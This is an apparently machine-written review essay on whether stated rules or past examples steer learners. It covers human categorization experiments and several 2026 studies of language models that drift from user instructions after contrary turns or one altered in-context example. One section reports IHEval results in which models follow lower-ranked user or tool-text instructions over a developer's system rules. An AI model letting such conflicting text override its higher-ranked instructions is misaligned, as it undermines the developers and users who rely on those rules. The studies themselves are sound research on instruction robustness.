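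The examples in these tests contain no information about what people think, which is the most useful thing an example could provide. The models had labelled the examples themselves by applying the definition. If a model has misunderstood good timing, examples labelled this way can't correct it, because the labels contain the same misunderstanding.

One smaller test did use examples with true answers. Models had to recognise the work of 12 humour writers, given either a description of the writer's voice or six pieces by that writer and six by others. Llama-70B did 4.8 percentage points better with the pieces than with the description, and Qwen2.5-72B did 4.6 points better. But the average gain over the two largest models from each family was only 2.2 points, less than the 5 points the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. The Llama and Qwen models in these tests date from 2024, so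 newer ones may use examples better.

### When to tell and when to show

If a norm is local and arbitrary, somebody who knows it should state it. One sentence about the left door can replace 200 steps of watching people leave. When nobody can state the norm, checking the model's beliefs with a separate program would help. A simple program could have compared GPT-5.6 Sol's belief about keeping its distance with what the other agents did, and reported the first move that contradicted that belief.

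When a platform has a written policy, the policy's text, including its exceptions, is a better starting point than precedents. Precedents are worth adding where rules overlap or moderators have to judge how far a rule reaches. They should include posts that moderators allowed as well as ones they removed, and someone has to update them when the policy changes. Laya shows that some models barely benefit, so a platform should measure the gain before it pays for longer prompts.

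For qualities that are hard to define, neither definitions nor examples have a clear advantage yet. A definition is easy to try, but the best evidence would come from giving a model examples that people have labelled and testing it against further labels from the same people. There does seem to be something to learn, because people often agree about such qualities. Spangher and colleagues identified 65 criteria on which larger models stopped improving, and found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of them. In those studies, people agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of the 37 criteria, including who the target of a dark joke is.

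## Do past examples pull a learner away from a rule it was given?

Tan and colleagues' 2019 system is designed to narrow a stated rule to fit past verdicts. People and language models can also depart from a rule without any policy of doing so, just because the current case resembles an earlier one.

### Builders and diggers

Noelle's *On the Normativity of Failing to Recall Valid Advice* describes an experiment in which Allen and Brooks (1991) had people sort drawings of imaginary animals into "builders" and "diggers". Everyone received a rule that was always right, such as "Builders have at least two of these features: an angular body, spots, long legs." They practised on eight animals, five times each, and saw after every answer which kind of home the animal made. They then sorted the same animals, mixed with eight new ones, without feedback.

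Each new animal had a twin among the practice animals that differed only in its spots. Whether the spots changed the category depended on the other two features:

| Body and legs | Twin without spots | Twin with spots |
|---|---|---|
| Angular, long legs | Builder | Builder |
| Angular, short legs | Digger | Builder |
| Round, long legs | Digger | Builder |
| Round, short legs | Digger | Digger |

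In the middle two rows, a new animal looks almost exactly like a practice animal from the other category. People got only about 55% of these misleading animals right, compared with about 80% of the other new animals. They were also slower on the misleading animals they got right.

Participants hadn't given up on the rule. In *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, the thesis behind this research, Allen (1990) reports that they usually noticed their mistakes immediately. Even when they concentrated on accuracy and took much longer to answer, the misleading animals still caused trouble, and fewer than half of the participants suspected that resemblance was the reason. The effect disappeared when Allen replaced the drawings with written lists of features.

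### What survived a stricter test

The table also shows a problem with the design, because people might make more mistakes on misleading animals without remembering their twins at all. Someone who checks the body and legs first can stop there in the top and bottom rows, since two matching features settle the answer. They need to check the spots only for the misleading animals. The animals with all three builder features, or none, are also the easiest to sort, and none of them are misleading.

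In *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (2006), Thibaut and Gelaes removed both problems by moving the spots to the middle of the rule and comparing only animals that required all three checks. Their 24 students in Liège, Belgium, misclassified 10% of the misleading animals and 6% of the others, not a statistically reliable difference. With the easier animals included, the error rates were 16% and 3%, closer to the original result. But students also made more errors on the practice twins of the misleading animals (17% against 9%), so those animals may have been harder.

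This study repeated a 1993 follow-up by Regehr and Brooks, not the 1991 experiment. It also left most of the practice animals out of the final test, and seeing them again might have strengthened the students' memories of them. With 24 students, the study had a good chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points but could easily have missed a small one.

The effect appeared again in a second experiment, where the twins differed in body shape instead of spots. Another group of people had picked these twins as the closer match 76% of the time. With the same controls in place, 20 students who had the rule on a sheet of paper in front of them throughout misclassified 45% of the misleading animals and 3% of the others.

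So a look-alike can pull people away from a rule they know and can see, but only if the resemblance is very close. In the first experiment, the twins shared four of their five features, and even that wasn't enough to produce a reliable effect.

Hahn, Prat-Sala, Pothos and Brumby (2010) found a subtler effect using features irrelevant to the rule. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) describes their experiments. People learned a rule that required three features, such as a central cross, a curly line on top and upside-down triangles on the sides. They saw 12 examples, three times each, then judged 96 new figures, half of which fitted the rule. Half of the figures that fitted the rule, and half of those that didn't, resembled the examples in their body and antennae, which the rule didn't mention. Someone who went by resemblance alone would therefore have been right half the time.

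People made mistakes on only 5–9% of the figures, but they were faster to accept a figure that fitted the rule if it also resembled an example. This didn't help them, yet it continued even when the researchers told them after each answer whether they were right. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* tried to reproduce the result with a computer model that could use either the rule or its memory of examples. But with feedback, the model learned to rely on the rule, and the effect of resemblance shrank.

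For norms, hesitation is much less worrying than the result with the builders and diggers, because a person who hesitates before leaving Casey's mug alone has still followed the rule.

### Is it reasonable to go by the examples?

Noelle suggests that the pull of examples might be rational. Teachers often give approximate rules, leave out exceptions or make mistakes, while similar things often do belong together. To test part of this idea, Noelle simulated the experiment with a model of ideal memory, which recalls whatever is most likely to be useful:

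P(needed | history, context) = P(needed | history) × ∏ P(feature | needed) / P(feature)

The first factor favours memories the person has used recently and often, while the product favours memories that match the features of the present situation. The product seems to favour the practice animals, because a rule in words shares no visual features with a drawing.

In the simulation, though, the rule was always the more useful memory, so the model followed it perfectly. It made human-like mistakes only after Noelle added a mechanism for rehearsing memories. Efficient recall alone therefore doesn't explain people's mistakes.

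A simpler reason to call them mistakes is that every practice animal fitted the rule, so practice confirmed the rule 40 times and gave people no reason to doubt it. A general distrust of teachers might justify looking for exceptions, but nobody had seen one.

### When people trust the rule too much

A false instruction can outweigh a learner's own experience. In *Instructional Control of Reinforcement Learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) asked people to choose between symbols that paid off with different probabilities, and falsely told them that a particular symbol was the best or the worst. People's choices continued to reflect what they had been told, despite experience to the contrary.

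The researchers compared two explanations. People might learn the true odds but let the instruction override them when they choose, or the instruction might distort what they learn. In the best-fitting model, the instruction distorted learning by giving extra weight to outcomes that agreed with it and less weight to those that didn't.

This can protect a false belief. Suppose someone has told you that a symbol is the best one, so you count each of its losses as half a loss. If it wins 40 times out of 100, its 60 losses count as 30, and its success rate seems to be 40 / (40 + 30), or 57%. You would then prefer it to a symbol that really wins half the time.

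Both effects can occur in the same person because they happen at different points. Resemblance affects what comes to mind when someone has to answer, even if the examples and the rule agree. A false instruction affects how much someone learns from outcomes that contradict it, especially if each outcome could be bad luck. A housemate who knows that Casey's mugs are off limits might give an example too much influence and grab one of them by accident because it looks like his own. He might also give examples too little influence and dismiss Casey's repeated "go ahead" as politeness.

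### Language models and contrary turns

Language models are trained both to follow instructions and to continue patterns in text. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested 13 models in conversations where the two conflict. A user told the model how to answer every question in the conversation, for instance by always saying "USA". The researchers then inserted between 1 and 50 turns in which the model seemed to have answered "EU" instead, and asked a new question.

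Some instructions required the same fixed words every time, as in this example. Others required a full answer, such as a translation into French after a series of translations into Russian. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all the lengths of conversation:

| Model | Fixed answers | Full answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
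| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

(Another table in the paper gives GPT-5.2 17% for fixed answers.) With fixed answers, nine of the 13 models were following the instruction at most 50% of the time by the third contrary turn, and four of those nine had dropped that low after one. Llama 3.3 70B still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 contrary turns.

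Reasoning before answering helped a lot in the two models that Camassa and Shiller tested this way. GPT-5.2 rose to 64% on fixed answers and 92% on full ones, and Hermes-4 rose to 68% and 60%. Hermes-4 sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning but then gave the wrong one. Allen's participants were somewhat similar, in that they knew the rule and immediately saw that they had broken it.

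Compliance also depended on what the instruction asked for. With fixed answers, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 49% of instructions on average, but it followed 87% of those to say something true or positive, such as "The earth is round", and only 6% of those to say the reverse. When it stopped saying that the earth was flat, it may have been following the pattern, or it may have preferred to say something true.

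### Was the user's silence evidence?

One might defend the models that switched. The user asked for "USA", got "EU" many times and never complained, so perhaps the user no longer minded. Suppose a user who still wanted "USA" would object to each wrong answer with a probability of 20%, while one who had stopped caring would never object. Each silent turn then favours the second explanation by 1 to 0.8:

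| Contrary turns without an objection | Odds in favour of "no longer minds" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 to 1 |
| 10 | About 9 to 1 |
| 50 | About 70,000 to 1 |

These odds don't include a prior, and a learner should start out fairly sure that users mean what they say. Switching could be sensible after 50 turns, but one turn gives hardly any evidence, so this reasoning doesn't justify the switch in models that had already dropped to 50% or below by then.

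Another result suggests that the models were mostly copying. Camassa and Shiller asked three of them to label each question "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but produces one-word answers. These answers pulled the models away from the instruction about as easily as fixed answers did. Varied sentences about an unrelated topic had less effect. If the models were working out what the user wanted, the user's reaction should affect them more than the variety of their own earlier answers.

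### One wrong example among several

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had four small language models work out an unstated rule from examples, such as which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stood for. They then altered one example to fit a different operation.

Altering one example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Models still lost accuracy when seven of the eight examples were correct. When the change turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the altered example 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B.

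Seven examples against one should be decisive. If each example has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and the choice is between addition and multiplication, seven additions and one multiplication favour addition by:

(0.9⁷ × 0.1) / (0.1⁷ × 0.9) = 9⁶ ≈ 531,000 to 1

The position of the altered example also mattered, although the example carried the same information in every position. Jiao and colleagues examined the models' internal activity and found that the middle layers represented both operations and the models settled on an answer only in the late layers. Switching off a few of the components involved improved performance by more than 10%.

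This result shows that an example can have far more influence than its value as evidence justifies. But the models were small and the conflict was among examples, so it doesn't show how they would treat a stated rule.

### One sentence that changes an instruction

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, gave a model an instruction that redefined a word, followed by just one sentence to complete. For example, they told the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then had it complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the word it replaced ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

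The researchers then put another sentence between the instruction and the test. Its effect depended on the instruction before it:

| Instruction | Sentence that followed | Effect on the instructed answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Letter" means mouse | "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost none |
| "Mouse" means letter | "The letter eats crumbs" | Reversed |
| "Letter" means mouse | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Reversed |
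| "Mouse" means letter | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Weakened |

The same sentences had little effect without an instruction. Simple repetition can't explain the whole pattern either. In the second and third rows, the model switched to the word it had just seen, but in the last row "mouse" became less likely right after the model had seen it.

Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model may treat a redefinition as evidence open to revision. That fits the second row, where the sentence uses the words in the opposite way to the instruction. The model's behavior in the third row is harder to justify. If "letter" means mouse, a speaker can still call a mouse a mouse, so the sentence doesn't contradict the instruction, yet the model dropped the instruction. The last row is also odd, because the speaker seems to ignore the redefinition but the model mostly kept to it.

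Part of the problem is that the instruction was about how to read a word, while the test measured which word the model would write, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tested only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and looked at its next word without letting it reason first.

### When one instruction outranks another

A learner has less room for interpretation if it knows which source takes priority. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on conflicts between sources of different rank. The system message, in which a developer sets general rules, ranked highest, followed by the user's message, the earlier conversation, and text from outside tools.

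The models, mostly from 2024, did badly when a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one. GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9 on the ordinary tasks to 70.0 on the tasks with a conflict, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 92.3 to 14.0. Adding a prompt that explained the ranking made no noticeable difference.

In one set of tests, past departures from a formatting rule in the system message lowered the average score, but a conflicting new instruction lowered it much more. The score was 79.6 when the whole conversation agreed with the rule. It fell to 68.9 and then 59.5 as more of the previous exchange broke the rule, and to 17.7 when the user's current message also conflicted with it.

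In Camassa and Shiller's study, Llama 3.1 70B was one of the models least swayed by examples, following the user's instruction for fixed answers 89% of the time. The two results are compatible because a model can be good at ignoring examples and still obey anyone who gives it an order. In that study it had to follow a user's instruction despite its own apparent past answers, whereas here it had to refuse a user.

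Zhang and colleagues' ranking also makes mistakes easier to identify. If a developer's rule outranks a user's request, the request is not evidence that the developer meant something else.

### Telling a mistake from a good inference

These experiments often don't distinguish between examples that pulled the learner away from the rule by mistake and examples that were good evidence the rule meant something else. For the builders and diggers, we know it was a mistake, because the rule was perfect and every example agreed with it. In Camassa and Shiller's longest conversations, we can't be sure. If Ann says "Don't touch my stuff!" and then hands a robot her mug every morning, the robot would lose points for literal obedience by taking it.

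To separate the two, an experiment should keep the rule and the examples the same but change how much the examples reveal about the speaker's meaning. Suppose a user asks for answers in French and ten answers in Russian follow. In one version, the user reads each one and thanks the model. In another, the user explains that the Russian answers came from somebody else's conversation. Here is how often four imaginary learners might then answer in Russian, if none of them would do so without the examples:

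| Learner | User thanked the model | Answers came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the examples | 0% | 0% |
| Treats them as evidence | 70% | 0% |
| Copies them | 70% | 70% |
| Does some of both | 70% | 40% |

The second column measures how much the examples mistakenly pull the learner away from the rule, and the difference between the columns measures how much the learner responds to evidence. A test with only the first column couldn't distinguish the last three learners. Camassa and Shiller ran a version in which the instruction mentioned the inserted turns, but their main results come from conversations without that warning.

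The experiment also needs a right answer for the first column. The researchers could ask real speakers to choose a rule, state it in their own words and then react to examples, and could keep a private record of what each speaker meant. Some speakers should mean exactly what they said, and others should have an exception in mind. A learner that always bends the rule, or never does, would then do badly with one of the two groups.

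Testing new cases that don't resemble the examples would also help. If a robot breaks a rule about Casey's things only when it sees a mug almost identical to one it may use, the resemblance is probably the cause. If it has instead concluded that the rule covers only things in use, we would expect it to also pick up Casey's unused umbrella, which looks nothing like a mug.

Asking the learner about its own behavior is less reliable. Most of Allen's participants didn't suspect that resemblance to past examples had misled them. When Camassa and Shiller asked models to predict their own next answer, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction only 14% of the time, but it followed it 93% of the time.
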